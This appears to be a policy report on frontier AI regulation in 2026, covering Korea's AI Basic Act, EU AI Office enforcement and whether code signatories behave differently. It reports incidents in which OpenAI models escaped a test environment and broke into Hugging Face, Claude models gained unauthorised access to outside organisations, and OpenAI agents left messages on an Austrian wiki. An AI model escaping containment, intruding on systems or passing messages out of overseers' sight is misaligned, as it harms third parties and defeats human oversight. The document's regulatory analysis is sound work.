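Lawmakers have proposed both tightening and loosening the Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Others would relax the labelling rules, for example by exempting simple photo editing. Developers hoping for a lighter Article 32 could end up with a stricter one, and under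 Kim's bill the state would decide which models count, instead of the developer.

### What the ministry has said

MSIT has not publicly answered BSA's filing point by point, so its response has to be inferred from what the government has done since. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote on 16 September that Korea must not slow AI down but needed brakes that work. He promised to keep preparing the institutions for carrying out the Act. Two weeks later the ministry set up a working group with industry to draft a national plan for AI safety, according to 이데일리's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026).

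The government has since moved closer to BSA's view that the Act itself needs revising. On 6 November the presidential committee on AI strategy decided that ministries should amend existing laws, including the AI Basic Act, before writing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Ten days later ZDNet Korea reported that the government had promised to adjust the Act to support companies' innovation. Neither the decision nor the promise postpones the notice. The amendments passed so far deal with other matters. One that took effect in July covers public bodies' purchases of AI and support for people who have difficulty using it. Another, in October, requires publicly funded projects to share their training data, according to 이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*.

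No final version of the notice had appeared by early December. A mid-November ZDNet Korea survey of frontier rules, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), supports this indirectly. It gives New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but describes Korea's duties only from the Act and its enforcement decree, with no deadline. The article would probably have mentioned the 24-hour rule if MSIT had adopted it.

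### Has anyone accepted that Article 32 applies?

Neither the ministry nor any company has publicly named a system that Article 32 covers, and there is no public record of a developer submitting safety results. Some systems may still qualify, since OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, and their much stronger successors may well have passed the Korean threshold of 10^26. Meta's Muse Spark Open probably has not, since the rough minimum for its training compute is about a thirteenth of that threshold. The stronger Muse Wonder could be closer.

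The law's design helps keep the matter private. An EU provider must notify the Commission even if it disputes that its model belongs in the systemic-risk category. In Korea, a developer that thinks its system does not meet one of the other tests may submit nothing. The representative's formal tasks include asking MSIT whether a system is high-impact, but not whether it falls under Article 32. The test about broad and serious effects on life, safety and rights leaves a developer plenty of room to decide that its system does not. Any results a developer does submit go only to the ministry.

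A foreign company would normally submit its safety results through its representative, and in August only Anthropic had filed a representative. A developer that has not done so has probably not submitted results either, though it could have shared them informally, since the large developers are in regular contact with the ministry.

*불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026) presented Article 32 as a limit Korea had already set while American executives were still debating whether to slow AI development. The comparison is too generous to the Act. Korea has a legal duty where the executives had a proposal, but ten months after the Act took effect, nobody outside the ministry could say which systems Article 32 covered.

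MSIT can also learn about frontier models through Korea's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body that had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026. According to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*, the institute had tested none of them before release, and Korea has no legal channel for receiving unreleased models. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI take part in government testing before launch. Article 32 requires developers to manage risk across a system's whole life and hand over the results, but not to give anyone access to a model. MSIT did not tell Money Today whether it would introduce testing before release. It defended its record by pointing out that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models.

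### Will the grace period end in January?

The grace period cannot end before 22 January 2027. By early December the ministry had announced neither an end date nor an extension.

The argument for an extension is that the ministry would otherwise begin enforcing Article 32 while its own notice was unfinished and the government was planning to amend the Act. The ministry has been less patient about representatives. Officials said in August that companies could not put off filing for much longer, and the duty to appoint one doesn't depend on the notice. A sensible compromise would be to end the grace period for Article 36 and keep it for Article 32, but the ministry has not proposed this. Even then, the immediate penalty for filing late would be a flat fine of KRW 20 million.

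### Korean developers and the threshold

Korean companies don't need a representative, so the frontier duties would affect them only through Article 32. None of the main Korean model developers has said publicly that its models are covered, and no published figure puts a Korean model near 10^26 FLOP. The government's plans suggest that Korean models are some way from that threshold. *'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다"* (서 and 안, 2026) reports that Bae told parliament on 6 October that the next round of a state-backed project to build Korean models aimed to come close to the open models used worldwide. He called frontier AI an additional project, needed because the technology had advanced faster than expected. *국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분*, by the law professor 이 (2026), also distinguishes the national models from frontier AI.

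Korean companies have paid more attention to the parts of the Act that already affect them. By late September, the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them (46%) about the transparency rules (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Companies wanted to know how to label AI-generated content and whether their products counted as high-impact. Six months after the Act took effect, 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported similar complaints about unclear criteria.

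The AI Safety Institute has published its evaluation of Kanana, a model from Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app. This goes further than the law requires of Kakao and gives outsiders more information than any developer has provided under Article 32. Naver and Samsung also made a pledge on frontier risk in Seoul, which applies whatever the size of their models.

If the frontier project succeeds, the first Korean system to meet all three tests may be one that the government helped fund. Its developer would send its safety results to MSIT, whose minister is promoting the project and has told parliament that Korea needs it.

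## What EU enforcement has meant for signatories and non-signatories since August 2026

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the European Commission had demanded information from more than 30 AI companies. There is no public record of it using those powers to evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk or impose a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies under the most visible pressure, have signed the whole EU code.

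### From dialogue to fine

The AI Office starts with technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission told providers would continue after August 2026 and might intensify.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's formal powers, which escalate in steps. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and answers. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but it needs a reason, such as insufficient answers from the company or an alert from the Scientific Panel about a systemic risk. The panel has 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), and a simple majority of them can issue an alert (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

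Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to meet its obligations, reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, take a model off the market. It may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that no further action is needed. The EU settles competition cases in a similar way, without a formal finding that the company broke the law.

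The EU can fine a developer for giving a misleading answer to an information request without first taking the other enforcement steps (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

| Step | What a signature could change | Public record by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | The code provides the agenda | In use since 2025 |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission promises signatories fewer | Requests in August and October 2026 |
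| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Nothing formal | None |
| Ordered measures (Article 93) | Nothing formal | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission takes code commitments into account | None |

In a dialogue with a signatory, the AI Office can ask whether the company has done what it promised. With Meta, which did not sign, it must first decide whether the company's own methods are good enough. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines also promise signatories "increased trust" and require more detailed answers from other companies. A signature matters less when the office decides whether to evaluate a model, because neither reason for an evaluation depends on it. Thorough reports from a signatory may give the office less reason to test its models, but so may good answers from any other company.

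Outsiders can therefore best judge the value of a signature by looking at who receives information requests. Christoph suggested in May that the AI Office could send one to every signatory as routine supervision, to find gaps before they became accepted practice, but the office chose its recipients differently.

### The security requests of August 2026

The Commission used its powers for the first time in the last week of August. It took two separate actions, which Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, described in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. One concerned security and went to some developers of what Virkkunen called the most advanced models. The Commission asked them:

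- how they protect their models, including the physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal them;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These questions closely follow the code's safety chapter, but the Commission can ask them of any developer of a systemic-risk model. In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

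Virkkunen did not name the developers that had received formal requests, but said the Commission had left some out because it had been in very close dialogue with them for months. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Two weeks later the Commission had still not disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said only that it was in close contact with both.

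The Commission's stated reason for sparing a company was that the company was in dialogue with it, not that it had signed the code. Signing makes dialogue easier, because a signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and model reports and can meet the regulator in the Signatory Taskforce. But a signatory that neglected those contacts could still have received a request, and a company outside the code could have avoided one through dialogue. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal exchange with the office. Receiving one in August was therefore weak evidence that the Commission suspected a company of wrongdoing.

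### The copyright requests

The Commission's other action was a request about copyright, sent to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for failing to respond.

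Press reports sometimes merge the two actions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. According to Euractiv, that figure covers only the copyright requests. Nobody outside the Commission knows how many developers received the security questions, but the number is probably much smaller, because few companies make models advanced enough to prompt them.

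The figure shows that the Commission looked beyond the code's signatories. Its list of signatories had only 22 names at the time, counting xAI, so at least nine of the companies were not on it. The real number is probably higher, since every signatory is unlikely to have failed to publish a summary or ignored the office's questions.

Signing the code did not give companies immunity either. The AI Accountability Lab lists 46 models from full signatories that, in its view, need a training summary but lack one. Virkkunen's description fit a signatory that had skipped the summary as well as it fit any other company.

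The copyright requests may have prompted some Chinese developers to comply. The lab found no training summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance or Tencent in early August, but by 2 December it listed summaries from all three. However, it may have overlooked earlier summaries, and there is no record of any of the three companies receiving a request.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before the public knew, according to a story carried by Euronext, the stock exchange operator. One official left open whether the Commission would follow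 up "more formally".

The next case put more pressure on OpenAI. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had also used an Austrian wiki to leave messages. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but Regnier would not say when. Cornelißen, drawing on press reports, writes that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the matter.

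Signing the code could count against OpenAI here, because the code sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, while the Act only forbids "undue delay". If the wiki case qualifies as a serious incident, the AI Office can compare OpenAI's report with a deadline the company accepted. With Meta, which did not sign, the Office would have to argue about what counts as undue delay.

On 11 September, Regnier told journalists that it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before. It had not yet announced even a formal request to either company, so the threat did not mean that a recall was near.

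The Commission took that step in early October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that it had demanded information from both companies. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape their developers' control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the Commission's page on the panel. Euronews reported on 14 October that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged them insufficient (Constantin).

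The Commission had said in advance that it would move from talks to a legal demand when talks fell short, and it did so here. OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests within about ten weeks of disclosing the summer incidents, even though they had signed the code, were in regular contact with the office and had reported the incidents early.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised the questions in late November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question goes beyond the incidents, since it concerns whether the methods that developers describe in their safety frameworks will keep working. Some of the questions may be follow-ups,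 since the summary appeared more than six weeks after the first demand.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers that report and quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The two accounts are compatible, because officials can prepare a case while they read the replies. But Bloomberg's report relies on unnamed sources, and the Commission had not opened proceedings by 6 December.

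### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

If the Commission opens a case, it will have to deal with the AI Act's exemption for research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Both summer incidents happened during tests, and lawyers questioned in October whether the Act applied to them.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might get around this by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument has some force because the Act's duties do not all start when a model goes on sale. Developers of systemic-risk models must already notify the Commission when they learn that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be well before release. An exemption for laboratory work is also harder to defend once the work has reached somebody else's computers. But lawmakers chose to exempt research,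 and a duty to assess risks during research comes close to regulating it.

The exemption would help a company much less if it had already put one of the models involved on the EU market when the incident happened. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to say which versions were available in the EU.

Signing the code doesn't settle this dispute, because the Commission can fine a company only on the grounds in the Act. Breaking a promise made in the code would not be enough if the law did not cover the test, but it would still matter as evidence. Both companies have told the AI Office in writing how they assess and contain risk, and investigators can compare what happened with those documents. A company outside the code must also explain its methods to the office, but it chooses the structure and may promise less.

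### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

There is no public record of a request, evaluation or formal case under the AI Act involving Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI or Zhipu. The Commission kept secret the names of the companies that received requests in August, so any of these six could be among them. Borak reported that some requests went to Asia, which makes it plausible that Chinese developers received them, but the recipients there could equally have been Korean or Japanese companies.

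Borak lists Meta's models alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's among those involved in the hacking incidents that preceded the August requests. Yet press reports on the autumn questions name only the two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission may have questioned Meta privately, or Meta's incident may have been less serious or had little to do with the EU. None of the reports explains Meta's absence.

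Meta refused to sign, and on the public record it has not yet faced the closer scrutiny that the Commission promised. The record also does not show that signatories fare worse. OpenAI and Anthropic drew attention because their models broke into other organisations and the two developers disclosed it. That could tempt a developer to keep quiet about its next incident, but concealing a serious one would break the Act, and the companies hit might disclose it anyway.

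xAI's position is mixed. The security requests covered the chapter it signed and the copyright requests one that it refused. It had published a training summary in July, a month before the copyright requests, so it was not an obvious target on that ground, though it could still have received one for leaving informal questions unanswered.

The Commission's cases against Meta and X, Elon Musk's social network, fall under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. A finding in either case would not establish that Meta or xAI had broken its duties as a model developer. Christoph describes the case against X as concerning content moderation, transparency reporting and deceptive design, and notes that the Commission later opened proceedings against Meta, TikTok and AliExpress.

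The May 2026 draft of the amendment that the EU adopted in July would have given the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built into very large platforms, and of systems whose developer also made the underlying model. If the adopted text kept those provisions, the office would supervise Meta's and xAI's own chatbots as well as the models behind them.

### Is the enforcement too weak?

Three AI policy nonprofits, The Future Society, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, made up of the EU's heads of state and government. Uuk reports that two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. In the letter, they argue that systemic risk rose sharply in 2026 because the newest models gained dangerous hacking abilities and some AI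 systems attacked European computers after their developers lost control.

The paper calls on the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step the law allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also recommends that the EU be able to check what companies report, such as how much compute they used and how their models performed in tests, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. It urges the EU to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and argues that these measures would benefit European companies too.

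Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen, replying to a member of the European Parliament, said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The safety unit's headcount isn't quite comparable with that target, because other units also work on these models. Still, a unit of 40 can hold serious talks with a dozen developers more easily than it can repeat their safety tests. The Scientific Panel and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, add expertise, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

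The complaint about pace is less convincing. The Commission sent its first requests about three weeks after its powers began. If it opens formal cases in December or January, it will have taken four or five months. It also took months to open its first case against a large platform under the Digital Services Act, and none of the early cases led to a fine within a year, even though that team had more staff and long experience of competition law. The lack of a fine by December 2026 is therefore consistent with the Commission's normal speed.

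That speed may be too slow for frontier AI, because developers replace their leading models within months. A case about a model tested in July 2026 could end after the company has stopped selling it. The Commission would then have to apply its remedies to the developer's methods, which carry over from one model to the next.

Practical arguments support the Commission's preference for dialogue. The AI Office learns about problems early when companies expect a conversation rather than a fine, and it heard about both summer incidents before the public did. Cooperation has also brought access to models. In May, before the Commission could compel access, OpenAI offered it for one model, while talks with Anthropic had not got that far, according to KFGO, an American radio station. Anthropic later offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, and by September the agency was testing models from both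 companies.

But dialogue depends on what a company chooses to hand over. The best evidence is the autumn exchange with OpenAI and Anthropic, which supports both sides. The companies volunteered documents, as the Commission hoped, but the AI Office found them insufficient, which is consistent with the letter's argument. The office has less information about developers that are less willing to talk.

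Dialogue is also hard for the public to assess. In November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, on its enforcement work, but it has published neither its requests nor the answers. An outsider can't tell whether the Commission spared a developer in August because its security was good or because its staff had met with officials.

Binding commitments could answer part of that criticism. If OpenAI or Anthropic offered specific changes to how it contains models during tests, the Commission could give them legal force without first having to win the argument about research. But, as Christoph warned, if the first structured dialogues produce only vague assurances, other developers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid a confrontation.

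## Whether companies that joined behave differently, and why companies join

The table shows what ten developers at or near the frontier have done under each regime. The EU column comes from the European Commission's list of signatories, the Hiroshima column from the OECD's register, and the Korean column from 이's report that only Anthropic had completed a filing.

| Developer | EU code (9 September 2026) | Hiroshima report (30 November 2026) | Representative filed in Korea (7 August 2026) |
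|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whole code | 2025 and 2026 | No |
| Anthropic | Whole code | 2025 and 2026 | Yes |
| Google | Whole code | 2025 and, almost certainly, 2026 | Applied, not complete |
| Microsoft | Whole code | 2025 and 2026 | No |
| Amazon | Whole code | 2025 only | No; duty not known |
| Mistral AI | Whole code | None, though it pledged one | No; duty not known |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | None | No |
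| Meta | None (refused in July 2025) | None | No |
| DeepSeek | None | Not eligible | No; duty not known |
| Alibaba | None | Not eligible | No; duty not known |

"Duty not known" means no source establishes whether the company does enough business in Korea to need a representative. A column for Korea's frontier duties would read "not known" throughout, because nobody outside the ministry can say whether any of the ten has submitted safety results under Article 32.

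Companies that accepted one of the voluntary regimes tended to accept the other. The regimes may be changing how companies behave, or companies with certain habits may join more regimes.

### Most safety frameworks are older than the code

Most large developers already had a safety framework of the kind the code requires, because they had promised one in Seoul in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) listed twelve companies with published frameworks. They included five of the six full signatories in the table, as well as Meta and xAI, which are not full signatories.

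Mistral was the exception. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed it among the companies that had made the Seoul promise but published no framework, and the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish one in July 2026. The code requires companies to send their framework to the AI Office but often doesn't require them to release a summary, so Mistral may have submitted a framework without publishing anything.

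Much of the chapter's content also had precedents. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared companies' documents with a draft of the safety chapter. For most measures in the draft's sixteen commitments, the researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies. Having a relevant passage is an easy test to pass, and the researchers stressed that they weren't judging legal compliance. Still, the finding supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims, made when they signed, that the code built on things they already did. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly described the code's model reports as "basically system cards".

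The existing frameworks promised rather little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, both full signatories, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

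One of the code's central demands is that a company decide in advance how much risk it will accept. Every company scored below 25% on this, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. The study covers only what companies published. Signatories may have given the AI Office something more precise, and a company could do more or less than its framework promises.

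### What signatories changed after July 2025

Google added harmful manipulation, one of the code's mandatory risks, to its Frontier Safety Framework. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) treats this match as evidence that the code was affecting what companies disclose. One of the index's leaders also helped to write the code. xAI published its overdue final framework in August 2025, within weeks of signing the safety chapter.

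OpenAI has given the fullest account of how a signatory supports the code, in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI had already cited most of the practices it lists there, such as system cards and outside testing, when it signed. The main new item on safety is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations.

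Some of that document's provisions probably wouldn't exist without the EU rules. They are modest, but a regulator can check them. The document makes OpenAI Ireland Limited the provider of the company's systemic-risk models in the EU and makes that company's board responsible for overseeing systemic risk. OpenAI also commits to deciding every six months whether the safety report on its most capable models needs an update, unless, for example, it plans to release a better model within a month. It will assess the whole framework at least once a year, and if it finds that it has not followed the code, it will write a plan to correct this.

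The section on harmful manipulation is less detailed. OpenAI sets out three tiers of rising capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. That may be right for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model. But OpenAI also seems to have included the section because the code has one.

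The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models in internal use that might get around oversight. A model that escapes during a test is a borderline case. OpenAI had disclosed such an escape, the break-in at Hugging Face, in the same month as its account of how it supports the code, but the account doesn't mention the break-in.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Three of the four companies had signed the code and one had refused, so signing did not prevent companies from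 weakening their pledges.

When the code came out, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would probably shift developers towards safer practices. A year later, the public evidence for this was mostly that signatories had written longer and more systematic documents. No company is known to have delayed or withheld a model because of the code.

### Model reports stay with the regulator

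Signatories send a safety report on each model to the AI Office, but outsiders rarely see more than the system card. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers are implementing the code and that its talks with them aim to improve how they assess and reduce risk, but it has given no example of a practice that improved.

Wan and colleagues scored thirteen companies on the flagship models they had in May 2025, before the code was published. Only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had tested for risks before release and reported the results on release. Three of those four later signed the code. Of the companies that had not done both, Google, Amazon and Mistral signed and Meta refused. A company's reporting before July 2025 was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would sign.

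### Training-data summaries arrived with enforcement

The public summary of training content is the easiest duty to check, and it applies equally to signatories such as Google and non-signatories such as Meta. If signing reflected a greater willingness to comply, signatories should have published their summaries first.

Joining did not lead major developers to publish the required summaries of their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. OpenAI had released GPT-5 five days after the duty to publish a summary began, and Google had released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies gave only very brief descriptions of training data in their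 model cards, much as before. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summary in March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026).

By mid-2026, Maynard had found summaries on the official template for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic or Mistral. Meta, which refused the code, had therefore met the duty to publish a summary before Anthropic and Mistral, which signed all of it.

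The number of summaries rose as the date for fines approached. The AI Accountability Lab's count went from 5 to 39 in the seven months to 7 August, five days after enforcement began, and reached 80 by 2 December. The lab may have found some summaries late, but that is unlikely to explain the rise from 5 to 39. Signatories seem to have published few summaries during the year of good faith that the Commission promised them.

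Signing isn't associated with better summaries either. The lab checks each summary against 242 points. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find and understand it. Nearly all developers in the table with a graded summary score between C and C+ for transparency and between D+ and C+ for usefulness. The best grades go to Pleias, a French signatory, and the Swiss AI Initiative, which has not signed. Both make open models.

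### What the independent scores show

Wan and colleagues scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of transparency, from training data to how they police misuse, and compared signatories with the rest. Signatories, counting xAI, averaged 11.2 points more. IBM, which scored 95, accounts for much of that lead. Without IBM, the signatories' average falls from 45 to about 38, against 34 for the non-signatories. Among the frontier developers in the first table, the six signatories with scores average 32, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek average 30.

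Signing could not have caused even that small gap, because the index scored models that companies had chosen as their flagships by May 2025. The researchers thought the code had so far had minimal effect on transparency. They also pointed out that the AI Act requires little public disclosure, so a public index could miss improvements in what companies tell the regulator.

A second comparison, *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), found almost no overall difference between signatories and other developers. This benchmark from Germany's federal printing company scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the AI Act. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 out of 42 and other models 26.3. Signatories did better on explaining how customers may use a model (63% against 47%), but worse on training data (45% against 51%) and on computing power and energy (6% against 17%).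 The researchers suggested that business models explain these differences. The signatories in their sample mostly sell access to models and need usage rules, while many of the other developers publish weights, which obliges them to document how a model is built. Many of the 39 models are also older than the code.

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to measuring safety. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute then averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Zhipu and Alibaba a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

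The four full signatories average 1.8 on the institute's scale, where an A is 4, and the four companies that signed nothing average 0.9. This gap overstates the effect of signing, because signing the EU code and filing a Hiroshima report are two of the index's ten indicators for information sharing. The grade for safety frameworks avoids that problem, and the next table shows it with two other measures. The summary grades are for one recent model from each company, with transparency listed before usefulness.

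| Developer | EU code | Framework published by December 2025 (METR) | Grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Training-data summary, 2 December 2026 (AI Accountability Lab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whole | Yes | B- | C, D+ |
| OpenAI | Whole | Yes | C+ | C+, D+ |
| Google | Whole | Yes | C | C+, C |
| Microsoft | Whole | Yes | Not graded | C+, C |
| Amazon | Whole | Yes | Not graded | C+, C+ |
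| Mistral AI | Whole | No | F | C, C |
| xAI | Safety chapter | Yes | D | C, C |
| Meta | None | Yes | C- | C, D+ |
| DeepSeek | None | No | F | D+, D+ |
| Alibaba | None | No | D- | None found |

Meta's framework earned a better grade than those of xAI, which signed the chapter on frameworks, and Mistral, which signed the whole code. The changes in grades over time don't favor signatories either. Between the winter edition, introduced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), and the summer one, only Meta's overall grade rose. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba stayed level, while OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu fell. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use between editions, which may explain some of the changes. The evidence also stops two months before enforcement.

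### California's law reaches both groups

Even a clear improvement among signatories in 2026 would be hard to credit to the code, because California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). According to Stelling and colleagues, the act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally, and it sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework.

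The law applies equally to companies that signed the EU code and companies that did not. Its threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the same as Korea's. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that analysts thought only a few models exceeded it at the time, including models from OpenAI and xAI, and expected the other major developers to follow soon. DeepSeek's models were below it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Meta had not signed the code, so signing cannot explain its improvement.

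OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's framework under California's SB 53 and its public summary under the EU code, which makes the two influences hard to separate. Its definition of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, follows SB 53, while its treatment of harmful manipulation and the role it gives the Irish board come from Europe. The risk tiers could come from either, or from OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework.

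The AI Act's own safety duties also influence companies that refused the code, as METR points out in a guide to frontier regulation. Legal duties complicate comparisons of training data disclosure too, because another California law has required developers to describe their training data since January. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions.

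The code's own effect is therefore easiest to see in the second half of 2025, after its publication and before SB 53 took effect. Google's addition of harmful manipulation and xAI's final framework both date from this period. But companies could anticipate California's law, and xAI was late in fulfilling an older promise, so Google's change is the clearest single case. There won't be another such period, because more jurisdictions are adopting similar rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares laws and bills up to June 2026, found that they are converging in broad outline but still differ on definitions and scope.

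### Four explanations for joining

If signing did little to change how companies behave, they must have signed for other reasons. The next table shows what four explanations predict and how well each fits three facts that are hard to explain.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Meta refused the EU code | xAI signed one chapter | Anthropic filed early in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of legal penalties | Most acceptance where fines are largest | Against | Against | Against |
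| Low cost, because the company already complies | Companies accept whatever needs little change | Mostly against | Fits for copyright, doubtful for safety | Fits |
| Dependence on a market or on government goodwill | Companies accept where they have most to gain or lose | Unclear | Unclear | Fits |
| Home-country politics | Companies from one country choose alike | Partly fits | Partly fits | No prediction |

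Fear of penalties is the weakest explanation for why companies joined. The EU's fines are by far the largest, so a company worried about them had good reason to sign the code of practice, the compliance route the Commission had approved. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, although the maximum fine is just as high for transparency and copyright. Anthropic filed in Korea even though the fine for not filing was about $13,000 and the ministry wasn't collecting it. Five developers also filed Hiroshima reports, although there is no fine for not filing.

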